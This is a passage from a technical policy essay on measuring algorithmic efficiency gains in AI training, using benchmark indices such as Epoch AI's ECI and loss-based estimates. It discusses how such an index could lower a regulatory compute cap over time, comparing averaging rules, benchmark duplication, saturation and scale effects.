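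### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI runs a continuously updated version of this scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the index uses the same S-shaped formula but fits it with Bayesian statistics, which give a range of plausible values for each model. Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A model qualifies for the index if at least four of its scores lie between 10 and 90 per cent, after adjustments for lucky guesses and known benchmark errors.

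Epoch AI's *ECI frontier trend* gives Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, a value of 162.5, with a 90 per cent interval of 159.3 to 165.8. In the original fit, the two models that anchor the ECI were 0.84 units apart, so k = 0.168 corresponds very roughly to 4 ECI points. At that rate, the top of Fable 5's interval represents about five times as much computation as the bottom. To turn the ECI into an efficiency index, a regulator would still have to add FLOP counts and an estimate of k.

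The basket keeps changing: Epoch AI's *Overview* counts 41 benchmarks, while its *Included benchmarks*, a list generated from the index's current settings, has 59. Epoch AI's *FAQ* explains that benchmarks carrying more signal count for more and that difficulty is inferred from the scores, so nobody assigns the weights by hand. Epoch AI gives the example of two equally difficult benchmarks, WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks with a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles with a slope of 0.21. A model must gain about 35 ECI points to go from 20 to 80 per cent on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI. The information that a score carries grows with the square of the slope, so if both benchmarks are equally noisy, ARC-AGI counts about seven times as much for a model near the middle of the scale. This weighting is sensible for estimating general ability, but it doesn't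 reflect how much each benchmark's tasks matter to a regulator.

The choice of benchmarks also doesn't reflect danger. Epoch AI looks for tests that are diverse, economically valuable, unsaturated and widely used. According to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, the general index contains almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, and Epoch AI had to add 34 to build a separate cyber version. The mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity versions can't be used to measure separate efficiency gains either, because Epoch AI scales them all to rise at the same overall pace as the general index.

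### Splitting a benchmark in two

Price statisticians check index formulas against axioms, which are simple properties that any reasonable index should have. One axiom is that units must not matter, so a price index should be the same whether shops sell flour by the kilogram or by the pound. The Rosetta method passes this test because stretching the capability scale multiplies Δb and k by the same number, which leaves the gain unchanged.

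The Rosetta fit fails another test, because splitting a benchmark into two of similar difficulty in effect doubles its weight, although the questions and answers are the same. In a price index, by contrast, a statistical office that divides bread into white and brown also divides bread's share of household spending, so the index stays the same. The Rosetta team acknowledges the flaw and suggests fitting the statistical model to individual questions instead, but many benchmarks publish only average scores. The problem arises easily. The ECI's list includes FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, four times, as two versions of each of two difficulty tiers. Where a model has scores on both versions of a tier, Epoch AI uses only the newer one, but FrontierMath can still count twice for that model, once for each tier.

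Lin and Lin (2026), in *Balance of Benchmarks*, measured how much repeating a benchmark changes model rankings. They took 148 benchmarks and 354 model configurations, added four exact copies of one benchmark, and did this for eight benchmarks. Models moved by an average of 5.9 places with plain averaging of standardised scores, and by 1.9 places with equally weighted S-shaped curves, which are close to the Rosetta method. Lin and Lin then gave each benchmark less weight the more others had similar descriptions, so that an original and its four copies each counted as a fifth of a benchmark. This cut the average movement to 0.6 places, though in the worst case one model still moved by 44.

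Their remedy needs care when scores are missing. If only a quarter of the models have scores on the copies, the original benchmark gets only a fifth of its proper weight for the other models, and the correction does slightly more harm than equal weighting. Lin and Lin solved this by calculating the weights separately for each model, using only the benchmarks for which it has scores. Benchmarks with similar descriptions may also measure different skills.

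These changes in rank matter for a cap because models at the top are close together. *BenchScope* (2026) examined a ranking based on six benchmarks, two of which were nearly redundant. Dropping one of the two moved the leading model to fourth place. In the Rosetta data, the ten most capable models lay within about 0.2 units of one another, which corresponds to a factor of 3.3 in computation.

A regulator can't count on the data to determine the weights. Lin and Lin found that equal weights predicted how models would rank on benchmarks left out of the fit about as well as their own corrected weights did.

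### Averaging unequal gains

Suppose that since the base year the computation needed has fallen 20x for coding, 3x for biology and 2x for persuasion. These numbers are invented, but measured progress also varies widely between tests. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites estimates that the price of using a model with a fixed capability falls by 9x to 900x a year, depending on the benchmark and the score chosen. Those figures include the effects of cheaper hardware and pricing changes. For one benchmark of graduate-level science questions, algorithms account for about 3.2x a year.

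With equal weights, the usual averages are:

arithmetic mean = (20 + 3 + 2) / 3 = 8.3

geometric mean = (20 × 3 × 2)^(1/3) = 4.9

harmonic mean = 3 / (1/20 + 1/3 + 1/2) = 3.4

The table applies each to a cap of 10^24 FLOP. Its last column shows the index if someone splits coding into two tasks, each with a 20x gain.

| Rule | Index E | Recalibrated cap (FLOP) | E after splitting coding |
|---|---|---|---|
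| Arithmetic mean | 8.3 | 1.2 × 10^23 | 11.3 |
| Geometric mean | 4.9 | 2.0 × 10^23 | 7.0 |
| Harmonic mean | 3.4 | 2.9 × 10^23 | 4.3 |
| Largest single gain | 20 | 5 × 10^22 | 20 |

The harmonic-mean cap in the table is the ordinary average of the caps that coding, biology and persuasion would have separately. Those caps would be 5 × 10^22, 3.3 × 10^23 and 5 × 10^23 FLOP. The arithmetic mean averages the efficiency gains instead, so coding, which has the largest gain, dominates it.

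Another axiom from price statistics, time reversal, favours the geometric mean. If an index doubles between two dates, measuring backwards from the later date should give one half. Measured backwards, the three gains are 1/20, 1/3 and 1/2, and their arithmetic mean is 0.29. Multiplying that by the forward figure of 8.3 gives 2.5 instead of 1, so the arithmetic index would show progress even if every requirement returned to its starting point. The product is 0.41 for the harmonic mean, which errs in the other direction, and exactly 1 for the geometric mean.

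The geometric mean passes the axiom but doesn't hold each capability constant. At its cap of 2.0 × 10^23 FLOP, a developer has about four times as much effective compute for coding as in the base year. It has 0.6 times as much for biology and 0.4 times as much for persuasion, so coding ability would keep rising while the other two fell.

One training run produces all of a model's skills at once, so the computation needed for each skill can't be added up the way a household adds up what it pays for bread and rent. If the new model must be at least as good as the old one at every task, the index is the smallest efficiency gain on any task, 2x. If it must be no better at any task, the index is the largest gain, 20x. Any average of the gains allows some abilities to improve in exchange for a decline in others.

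### Risk, use and the most dangerous task

Weights can also reflect how much each task matters. With weights w that sum to 1, the geometric index is the product of each gain raised to its weight:

E = 20^(w_coding) × 3^(w_biology) × 2^(w_persuasion)

Weighting by use comes closest to what statistical offices do. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, weights capabilities in its *Capability Indexes Methodology* by how often each appears in the real tasks of a field such as law or medicine. Records of work are harder to dispute than judgements about danger, and they can be updated as work changes. If coding makes up 80 per cent of use, persuasion 15 and biology 5, the index is 12.9 and the cap 7.8 × 10^22 FLOP. But the cap exists because of what a few people might do with a model. Helping to design a pathogen would have almost no weight in any survey of ordinary work, so a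 breakthrough in that capability would barely change the index.

Weighting by risk fits the purpose better. With weights of 60 per cent on biology, 30 on coding and 10 on persuasion, the index is 5.1 and the cap is 2.0 × 10^23 FLOP. But there is no survey of catastrophes from which to take these weights, and each government could argue for those that suit its own developers. Averaging risks is also questionable, because a decline in persuasive ability does not reduce the danger from a greater ability to design pathogens.

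Barnett's condition for lowering a threshold is that developers could train catastrophically dangerous models beneath it. A single sufficiently dangerous ability would meet that condition, whatever the average across tasks. This supports basing the index on the most dangerous task alone, which also makes splitting or duplicating tasks harmless and lets testers concentrate on measuring one task well. If that task is biology, the index is 3 and the cap is 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP. But the regulator has to know which task is the most dangerous. Under this cap, effective compute for coding would be nearly seven times its base-year level, which would be a serious mistake if automated cyberattacks turned out to be the greater danger.

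Using the largest gain among several dangerous tasks avoids having to choose among them, but it is sensitive to measurement error. Suppose ten tasks all have a true gain of 3x, and each estimate is typically off by a factor of about 1.6 in either direction. The highest of the ten estimates will usually be around 6.5x, and the cap will be less than half what it should be. Adding tasks to the list can lower the cap but never raise it. For a cap meant to prevent catastrophe, the largest gain still seems a better rule than any average, provided that the list is short and the regulator measures the gain on each task carefully.

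### Saturation under a cap

Scores measure capability less precisely as they approach 100 per cent. On ARC-AGI, one ECI point corresponds to about five percentage points for a model scoring 50 per cent, but only one for a model scoring 95. With the rough conversion above, a scoring error of one percentage point changes the estimated computation by about 5 per cent in the middle of the range and by 28 per cent near the top. Benchmarks that are too hard have the same problem. The Rosetta team thinks its fit overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks because few models score well on them.

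*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) studied saturation in 60 benchmarks. It compared the gap between the best and fifth-best model with the statistical error in that gap, and found that 29 of the benchmarks were highly saturated. Benchmarks with more questions were less saturated, and older ones tended to be more saturated. Keeping the questions private made no measurable difference, although only four of the benchmarks were private.

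In principle, a cap that held capability at a fixed level y* would end most saturation, because the best legal model's scores would stop rising. The regulator would then need a different kind of test from the ECI, which requires ever harder benchmarks to follow a moving frontier. *A benchmark is a sensor* explains that questions of roughly equal difficulty make a test very sensitive within a narrow range, while a wide mix of difficulties covers a wider range but gives noisier results at each level. A regulator interested only in y* could put nearly all its questions near that level. The test would stay useful even if some models went far beyond y*, because the regulator could look for the smallest training run that still reaches it.

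Some tasks would probably still saturate. A cap based on an average lets the fastest-improving abilities grow, so in the example above models would eventually reach the maximum score on the coding tests. If the index understates efficiency, the cap will be too loose and scores could rise on every task. Akhtar and colleagues also suspect that developers' repeated optimisation against the same tests makes scores converge over time, though their data can't establish the cause. If such tuning raised scores without improving ability, the regulator would mistake the increase for a gain in efficiency and lower the cap too far. Replacing the questions regularly would limit this problem, but each new set would have to be exactly as hard as the last. At k = 0.168, an error of 0.1 capability units in matching difficulty would change the cap by a factor of 1.8.

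## Whether loss-based and capability-based indices diverge

If a loss-based index and a capability-based index always gave the same cap, a regulator could test models on fixed texts and ignore the arguments over benchmark weights, duplication and saturation. The two indices must agree under one condition, which real models only partly meet.

### The condition for agreement

Suppose that a model's task performance y depends only on its loss L:

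y = h(L)

The function h can have any shape, provided that performance always rises as loss falls and that h is the same for every training recipe and every set of training data. The runs that reach a loss of ℓ are then exactly the runs that reach a performance of h(ℓ), so the cheapest run is the same by either measure. This holds in the base year and in year t, which makes the two indices equal:

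E_loss(ℓ) = E_task(h(ℓ))

The loss index and the task index have to be measured at corresponding levels of performance. If efficiency gains are larger at high performance than at low performance, a loss index measured at a low level and a task index measured at a high one will differ even though the condition holds.

The condition would also solve the weighting problem. If every task in a basket met it, every task would show the same efficiency gain, so the average gain would be the same whatever the weights.

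Small departures from the condition matter a great deal. Suppose that newer models do as well on tasks as base-year models whose loss is lower by a fraction s. If loss falls as C^(−a), where C is computation, a base-year recipe would need (1 − s)^(−1/a) times as much computation to lower its loss by that much:

E_task = E_loss × (1 − s)^(−1/a)

The exponent a is small for language models. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer lowered loss by 4.6 per cent, a reduction that would otherwise have taken 7.2 times as much computation. If s were also 4.6 per cent, the capability-based index would be about seven times the loss-based one, and the cap would be about one-seventh as high. A steeper scaling law would reduce the ratio between the two indices.

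### Different recipes, same data

Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, call the relation "perplexity-capability correspondence" and claim it only for models trained on the same data. They assume it, relying on an earlier study that tested it.

In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) compared more than 6,000 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. They plotted each checkpoint's loss on general text against its loss on test questions, then changed one feature of training at a time to see whether the curve moved. Replacing Llama, a transformer, with Mamba, which has a very different architecture, barely moved it. Model size, context length and optimizer settings had little or no effect, and the tokenizer had a minor effect once they measured loss per byte. Some published models were off the curve, possibly because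 those models used the same parameters to read tokens in and to predict them.

Differences between architectures therefore have the least evidence behind them of the ways the condition could fail. But Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained their own models at only about 420 million parameters. They also measured task performance as the loss on the correct answer, whereas a capability basket usually counts how many answers are right. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, Mamba never did better than guessing, yet its loss on the correct answers followed the curve. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites an argument that counting only a model's top-ranked answer weakens the relation with loss. A model can give the right answer a higher probability than before and still rank a wrong one above it.

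### Tasks that improve in jumps

On some tasks, models score no better than chance until their loss falls below a threshold, and then improve quickly. This steep relationship h between loss and score does not by itself make the indices diverge. If all models cross the threshold at the same loss, the run that crosses it with the least compute is the same by both measures.

Below the threshold, where h is flat, every model scores at chance. The least computation that reaches that score is close to zero in any year, so the ratio F_0 / F_t is meaningless. A regulator could easily face this problem. If no model under the original cap could help design a pathogen, the base year provides a loss to hold constant but no useful score on that task.

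The condition requires only that performance rise as loss falls, so tasks that get worse violate it. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement in only 18 of them (39 per cent). Performance on the other 28 improved in jumps, was noisy, showed no trend, rose and fell, or declined. The 39 per cent figure probably understates how many tasks meet the condition, because the paper required a close fit to a straight line after a simple transformation, and a task that improves in jumps may still meet the condition.

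Some of the irregularity also came from the way researchers ran the tests. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, rose and fell in one group's experiments but followed a clean trend in another's, which differed in details such as the number of answer choices. Scores on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed a trend only when the models covered a wide enough range of loss.

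Task scores are more predictable in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025), which finds that the logarithm of accuracy on several popular benchmarks follows a simple power law in training FLOP if the ratio of tokens to parameters stays fixed. A regulator could then extrapolate F_0(y) from small runs without using loss. But even if the curve for one recipe and data set is predictable, another recipe or data set may have a different curve.

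### Different data

Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that changing the training data moved their curves substantially. Even removing duplicate documents from one data set, the Pile, shifted its curve slightly. *Capability Salience Vector* (2025) likewise reports that open models with the same validation loss can perform differently on tasks.

The choice of test text makes this harder to correct for. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared models trained on two web-based collections, C4 and RedPajama, on a question-answering task called CoQA. When they measured loss on C4 text, the RedPajama models reached good scores at a higher loss than the C4 models did. When they measured loss on computer code instead, using the same models and task scores, the order reversed.

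Modest changes to the data seem to weaken the link between loss and capability less. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, trained models of 14 to 600 million parameters on fresh text, repeated text and machine-written paraphrases. They report that improvements in validation loss carried over to benchmark scores across these settings. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) tested seven ways of varying a limited supply of training text, at 150 million parameters. All seven beat the baseline's average accuracy of 41.0 per cent on five benchmarks, but the order of the models by loss didn't quite match their order by accuracy. The study dropped five of its original ten benchmarks because they couldn't distinguish models of that size. In both studies the extra training text came from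 the original collection, whereas an efficiency index has to compare collections assembled years apart by different methods.

In September 2026, Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han published an experiment on that larger change on the Dwarkesh Podcast website. They took one public training recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2. The datasets ranged from OpenWebText, which gathered pages linked from the forum Reddit, to UltraFineWeb, which is heavily filtered web text. They trained combinations of recipe and dataset from scratch at five compute budgets between 10^17 and 10^19 FLOP, using the same tokenizer and context length. At 3.16 × 10^18 FLOP, they trained all 49 combinations.

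Patel and Han ruled out a comparison by loss because the training data varied. Instead, they scored the models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice benchmarks, and asked how much compute each newer recipe or dataset needed to match the 2019 version. At 10^19 FLOP, better data reduced the compute needed by 12.0x over the six years, and better recipes reduced it by 3.7x. The 2025 recipe and data together reduced it by 1.57x a year, or about 15x in all, which is less than the product of the separate reductions.

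These figures make divergence more likely, because loss tracks task performance fairly well when recipes change but poorly when data changes, and most of the measured gain came from data. Patel and Han's 12.0x does not measure the divergence, however, since better data may also lower loss on general text. Only the gain from matching the data to the tasks would be unique to a capability-based index. Patel and Han mention that builders of recent collections train a classifier to predict which documents will improve a model's performance. In Epoch AI's newsletter, Ho describes current training data as heavily processed and strongly targeted at the tasks developers care about. He thinks that tuning to benchmarks makes progress look only a little faster than it is, because models generalise to some extent.

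A loss-based index could also show progress when task scores fall. A model trained on the Pile, a mixture of 22 sources that include medical papers, computer code and court opinions, did much worse on OLMES than one trained on the older OpenWebText. Patel and Han suspect that little of this material helps with multiple-choice questions in ordinary English. On a test text containing code and law, the model trained on the Pile would presumably have had the lower loss, and a loss-based index would have recorded an improvement.

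The two measures ranked one pair of recipes differently. At 10^19 FLOP, the NeoX recipe scored worse than the GPT-2 recipe on tasks but had a lower loss on a held-out sample of educational web pages. This is weak evidence of divergence, because NeoX had beaten GPT-2 on tasks at the smaller budgets, and Patel and Han think benchmark noise may explain the reversal.

Patel and Han also warn that the recipe gains are less certain than their error bars indicate, because they tuned little besides the learning rate. Limited tuning was a problem for Lourie, Cho and colleagues in models of 4 to 34 million parameters. They found no reliable scaling law when they tried 4 or 16 combinations of settings per size, and they needed 256 to get an accurate one. Patel and Han's smallest budget corresponds to a model in that size range, with about 30 million parameters at the common rule of thumb of 20 tokens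 per parameter.

### Training after the main run

Most developers train a model further once it has learned to predict text, for example by rewarding it for correct solutions to mathematics problems. This post-training need not lower the model's loss on ordinary text, and Ho and colleagues deliberately left it out of their estimate. A loss-based index that stops at the end of the main training run counts post-training as a gain of exactly 1x, which means no gain.

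*Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (Epoch AI, 2025), by Anson Ho and Arden Berg, estimates the gain on tasks from reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem in many steps before answering. Ho and Berg fitted an S-shaped curve relating the benchmark scores of OpenAI's GPT models to their pre-training computation. They used it to estimate how much computation a GPT model would have needed to match o1, a reasoning model, and divided that by the computation used for GPT-4o, o1's likely predecessor. The result was about 9x on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. Estimates for other pairs of models and for two mathematics benchmarks ranged from 1x to 100x, with a central value of about 10x. Ho and Berg think reasoning training probably added less than 20 per cent to the computation for these early reasoning models.

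All else equal, a 10x gain would cut a cap of 10^24 FLOP to 10^23 under a capability-based index and leave it unchanged under a loss-based one. But part of the gain comes from letting the model write more before it answers. Ho and Berg compared versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking, and attributed roughly half of the gain to training and half to thinking time. If the two contribute equal factors, each is worth about 3.2x, and a tester who switched extended thinking off would set the cap near 3.2 × 10^23. The philosopher Toby Ord has put more weight on thinking time. He treats the training mainly as a way to make longer answers useful, and those answers require extra compute each time someone uses the model.

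Ho and Berg's results count against the condition, although they did not measure loss. If every task score depended only on loss, one model's scores on two benchmarks would imply the same loss and the same equivalent computation. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its longest thinking time, the gain from reasoning was four times larger on a mathematics benchmark than on GPQA Diamond. Reasoning hardly improved results on GeoBench, which asks where a photograph was taken. The individual estimates are rough because data were scarce and Ho and Berg had to guess which model each reasoning model was based on. The overall pattern is harder to attribute to noise, since reasoning helped a great deal in mathematics and almost not at all in creative writing.

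Post-training can reverse the order of two models. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) varied weight decay, a setting that pulls a model's parameters towards zero during training, while keeping the model's design, size and amount of data the same. Among the models with a billion parameters, a weight decay of 0.1 gave the lowest validation loss, 2.6088, while a value of 1.0 gave 2.7064. After fine-tuning, the model trained with a weight decay of 1.0 did noticeably better on tasks. A loss-based index would therefore rate the more useful recipe as less efficient. In all five groups of models, lower loss went with better task results in some comparisons, but three groups also had exceptions.

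### A fivefold gap between two estimates

After two years, a cap of 10^24 FLOP would fall to about 1.4 × 10^23 under the central loss-based estimate and to 2.8 × 10^22 under the central estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. The evidence on data and post-training suggests that measuring capability instead of loss may explain part of this fivefold gap, but the two estimates also cover different periods and models and use different statistical methods.

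The difference in period alone could produce the gap. Ho and colleagues used models from 2012 to 2023, whereas the Rosetta data run into 2025. The Rosetta team found that frontier capability rose by 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and by 0.69 afterwards. If k is 0.168 and training computation grew 4.5-fold a year throughout, those rates imply efficiency gains of 1.8x a year before the change and 13x after it. The loss-based rate, 2.7x, lies between them. On the earlier period alone, the capability-based index would have given the looser cap. This calculation is rough, because computation may not have grown steadily and the acceleration is uncertain. The team's method reported an acceleration in 38 per cent of simulations that had none.

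The models also differ, since the loss data consist mostly of small training runs, while the Rosetta estimate follows the most capable models of each date. Changing only the model family used to estimate k moves the gap from about twofold, with LLaMA 2, to more than fiftyfold, with LLaMA 3.1.

The uncertainty ranges also overlap. The loss-based interval for the cap, 2.5 × 10^22 to 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP, just includes the capability-based central estimate. The Rosetta range, 4 × 10^20 to 10^24 FLOP, easily includes the loss-based central estimate. This overlap isn't evidence that the two estimates agree, because ranges this wide would overlap even if the true values differed by a factor of five or more.

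Capability-based estimates differ more from one another than the central Rosetta estimate differs from the loss-based one. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) drew a trend through the models that had reached each capability level with the least computation so far. For 2023 to 2025, it estimated a gain of 16x to 60x a year, including post-training.

| Estimate | Yardstick | Period | Gain per year | Cap of 10^24 FLOP after two years |
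|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Ten easy benchmarks | 2019–2025 | 1.57x | 4.1 × 10^23 |
| Ho and colleagues | Loss | 2012–2023 | 2.7x | 1.4 × 10^23 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 38 benchmarks | up to 2025 | 6x | 2.8 × 10^22 |
| MIRI | Capability scores | 2023–2025 | 16x to 60x | 2.8 × 10^20 to 3.9 × 10^21 |

### Both yardsticks on the same models

A direct test would apply both measures to one set of models. Researchers would train a base-year recipe and a current recipe, each on base-year data and on current data, at several sizes and with thorough tuning. They would also post-train a copy of every model. For each model they would record the loss per byte on fixed texts and the score on the capability basket, with the same limit on thinking time. From the resulting curves they could calculate both indices and their ratio:

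R = E_task / E_loss

If the indices agree, R is 1. Because both indices come from the same training runs, an error in counting FLOP affects them equally and cancels out in R. The researchers could resample the runs, recalculate R each time and see whether the resulting interval excludes 1. This test is much more sensitive than checking whether two published intervals overlap.

The design would also show what causes any divergence. On present evidence, R should be close to 1 when only the recipe changes, and should depend on the test text and the tasks when only the data changes. Post-training should push it well above 1 for mathematics. The researchers would need several test texts, given the reversal that Lourie, Hu and Cho found. If R were 3 on web pages and 0.5 on code, the choice of text would matter as much as the choice between loss and tasks.

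An index could also use a measure that lies between loss and capability. *SuperValid* (2026) generates a separate validation text for each field of ability and uses an S-shaped curve to convert the loss on that text into a predicted score for the field. An index built on these predicted scores would keep the smoothness of loss while allowing progress to differ between fields. It would still require each field's curve to be the same for models trained on different data.

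Patel and Han have already trained many of the models the experiment requires. Measuring the loss of their 49 models on a few fixed texts would take little compute compared with training them, although they trained each pair in the grid only once and did no post-training. Scale is the harder problem, because their largest budget is 100,000 times smaller than a cap of 10^24 FLOP. They expect careful data selection to matter less for large models, which have spare capacity for mediocre text, so the ratio could be quite different near the cap. Measuring it there would mean training the base-year recipe with about K_0 FLOP, which is more than the recalibrated cap allows. The regulator would therefore have to exempt the run or complete it before the first adjustment.

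## Choosing the base year, reference architecture and scale

An efficiency gain measured at 10^19 FLOP applies to a cap of 10^24 FLOP only if it is equally large at both scales. The historical regressions assume that it is. If they are right, a regulator gets the same cap from almost any base year, any reference architecture (the model design used as the standard of comparison) and any reference scale (the training FLOP at which designs are compared). If the gain varies with scale, any of these choices can change the cap by a factor of ten or more.

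### When the base year cancels out

If better methods cut the FLOP needed for every level of performance by the same factor, the choice of base year changes only the units of the index, like choosing the year in which a price index equals 100. On a graph of performance against the logarithm of training computation, each improvement moves the whole curve to the left without changing its slope, which Epoch AI's newsletter describes as a parallel shift. If the index is 1 in 2024, 3 in 2025 and 9 in 2026, changing the base year to 2025 divides every value by 3, giving 1/3, 1 and 3. Under either series, the cap falls by two-thirds between 2025 and 2026.

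Konüs's price index P_t(u) is the same for every standard of living u only if rich and poor households who face the same prices divide their spending in the same proportions. Economists call such preferences homothetic. Real households don't have them. Poor households spend a larger share on food, so a rise in food prices increases their cost of living more. Similarly, if training methods help large runs more than small ones, the efficiency gain depends on scale.

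Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, define this function by comparing two methods at equal performance. If the old method reaches some performance with C FLOP, the new method reaches it with

C / f(C)

The shape of f depends on the two scaling curves. Suppose the loss of each method follows

L = L_min + A × C^(−a)

where a is the exponent that sets how steeply loss falls towards its floor, L_min. Setting the two losses equal gives

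f(C) = (A_old / A_new)^(1 / a_new) × C^(1 − a_old / a_new)

If the two methods' power laws have equal exponents, the efficiency gain is the same at every level of compute C. If the new method's curve is steeper, the gain grows with C for as long as the power laws hold.

### Small experiments, extended to 2023

Gundlach and colleagues tried to identify the inventions behind the 22,000x gain that the regression by Ho and colleagues implies for 2012 to 2023. They began with ablations, experiments that swap one modern component for an older one and measure how much more computation the model needs. On a transformer with 3.6 million parameters, a newer activation function (the nonlinear step inside each layer) reduced the computation needed by a factor of 1.17, a newer way of encoding word order by 1.44, and an earlier placement of the normalisation step by 1.87. The choice of learning-rate schedule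 made less than 5 per cent difference. Reverting four components together increased the computation needed by a factor of only 1.33, less than the separate gains would suggest.

They then trained transformers and LSTMs at a range of sizes. LSTMs are an older type of network that reads text one token at a time. Loss fell with an exponent of 0.067 for the LSTMs, 0.089 for transformers built from older components, and 0.093 for modern transformers, so the later refinements to the transformer hardly changed the slope. At a loss of 5.3, which a transformer reaches with about 10^15 FLOP, the modern transformer needed 7.9x less computation than the LSTM. At a lower loss, it needed 29x less.

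The other change that depended strongly on scale was a new way of dividing computation between parameters and data. Kaplan and colleagues published a rule in 2020 that put most additional computation into parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues corrected it in 2022 with the Chinchilla rule, named after their model. For a run of 10^24 FLOP, the Kaplan rule gives about 1.2 trillion parameters and 140 billion tokens, while the Chinchilla rule gives about 41 billion parameters and 4 trillion tokens. Gundlach and colleagues used Hoffmann's published loss equation to calculate the gain from this change and did not train models to measure it.

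Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for the largest runs of 2023, the switch from LSTMs to transformers raised efficiency 352x, the Chinchilla correction 3.7x and everything else 2.6x, for a total of about 3,360x. Most of the 2.6x is a literature estimate of 2x for mixture-of-experts designs, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Since gains multiply, they compare the logarithms of the gains. On that measure, the transformer switch and the Chinchilla correction, both of which depend on scale, account for 88 per cent of the total. At 10^16 FLOP, they put progress at perhaps 20x, less than the 32x that Moore's law would give over ten years. Spread over eleven years, 3,360x is 2.1x a year and 20x is 1.3x a year. After two years, a regulator who extrapolated these rates would cut a cap of 10^24 FLOP to 2.3 × 10^23 at the faster rate and 5.8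 × 10^23 at the slower one.

The weak point is the extrapolation from the experiments to 2023. According to Epoch AI, the LSTM runs stopped below 10^17 FLOP, so the 3,360x figure extends a line by five orders of magnitude, and a cap of 10^24 FLOP would require extending it by seven. Over that distance, small errors in the slope can change the total greatly. When Gundlach and colleagues held the loss at 10^16 FLOP to its measured value and varied the gap between the exponents by 25 per cent in either direction, the total ranged from 485x to 35,860x. When they varied the gap without fixing the curve to a measured point, it ranged from 17x to 2.16 million. The paper's abstract gives a total of 6,930x for the same period, about twice the figure in its main text.

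The LSTMs may have been badly tuned, which is a more serious concern than random error in the fit, since the points lie close to their lines. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers but have put much less effort into large LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues mention a precedent in stochastic gradient descent, an older optimizer that researchers long considered much worse than newer ones for transformers, until a 2025 study found settings that made the difference very small. Better settings for large LSTMs could likewise shrink the transformer's advantage.

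The experiments also leave out data quality and post-training. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites a literature estimate of about 3x for better datasets but does not include it in the 3,360x. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* adds that the experiments omit methods for handling long texts, which are probably very important. The experiments trained models on sequences of 128 tokens, so they would not show the benefit of these methods.

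Earlier evidence on scaling exponents is mixed. Droppo and Elibol found in 2021 that transformers had a steeper curve than LSTMs on speech, while Bansal and colleagues found little difference among several translation architectures, including a transformer-LSTM hybrid. The experiments make it credible that the transformer's advantage grows with scale, at least up to 10^17 FLOP, but they are much weaker evidence for how large that advantage is at 10^24 FLOP.

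### The same models at 63 per cent and zero

The most important result for an index is that measured efficiency can grow without any new invention. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts transformers that share one design, with each year's model trained on more computation than the last. The efficiency gain of these models over LSTMs grows by about 63 per cent a year, but their gain over dense transformers, which use all their parameters for every token, stays at 2x.

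The fitted exponents explain the first figure. If C_new is the computation of the newer model, its advantage over an LSTM grows as

C_new^(a_new / a_old − 1) = C_new^0.39

Training runs that grow 3.5-fold a year are enough to produce an apparent efficiency gain of 3.5^0.39, or 1.63x a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress* gives a simpler example. If transformers are N times as efficient as LSTMs at 2018 scale and 10N times as efficient at 2025 scale, the usual method yields an extra tenfold algorithmic gain, even though the example assumes that no algorithms improved in those seven years.

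Applied to a cap of 10^24 FLOP over five years, the two growth rates give

10^24 / 1.63^5 = 8.7 × 10^22

10^24 / 1^5 = 10^24

The unchanged cap is correct if developers already knew the mixture-of-experts design in the base year. The least computation needed to reach y* is then the same after five years as at the start, so E is still 1. The index based on LSTMs would tighten the cap more than elevenfold even though no one had discovered anything new.

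It is tempting to blame the LSTM for being out of date, but an outdated reference does no harm by itself. Let F_ref(y*) be the computation that the reference architecture needs to reach y*. The growth of the measured gain between the base year and year t is

[F_ref(y*) / F_t(y*)] / [F_ref(y*) / F_0(y*)] = F_0(y*) / F_t(y*)

The reference cancels out, along with any error in estimating it. The 63 per cent appears only because each year's comparison uses a higher level of performance than the last. An index that held performance at y* would show no growth against LSTMs either.

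The choice of reference still matters in practice, because an old design may never reach y*. The safest course is to leave out the third architecture and compare the base year's best recipe directly with today's best.

### The scale that a cap requires

Which scale the index needs follows from the definition of y* as the best performance that K_0 FLOP bought in the base year. A new method with gain f reaches y* with K_0 / f(K_0), so as long as f(K_0) is above 1 the recalibrated cap is

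K_1 = K_0 / f(K_0)

The adjustment therefore has to use the efficiency gain at the cap. Measurements from small experiments or from the largest commercial models are useful only as evidence about f(K_0).

An invented example shows the cost of measuring elsewhere. Let the new method have a gain of 10x at the cap of 10^24 FLOP, and let the gain rise fivefold whenever scale rises a hundredfold:

f(C) = 10 × (C / 10^24)^0.35

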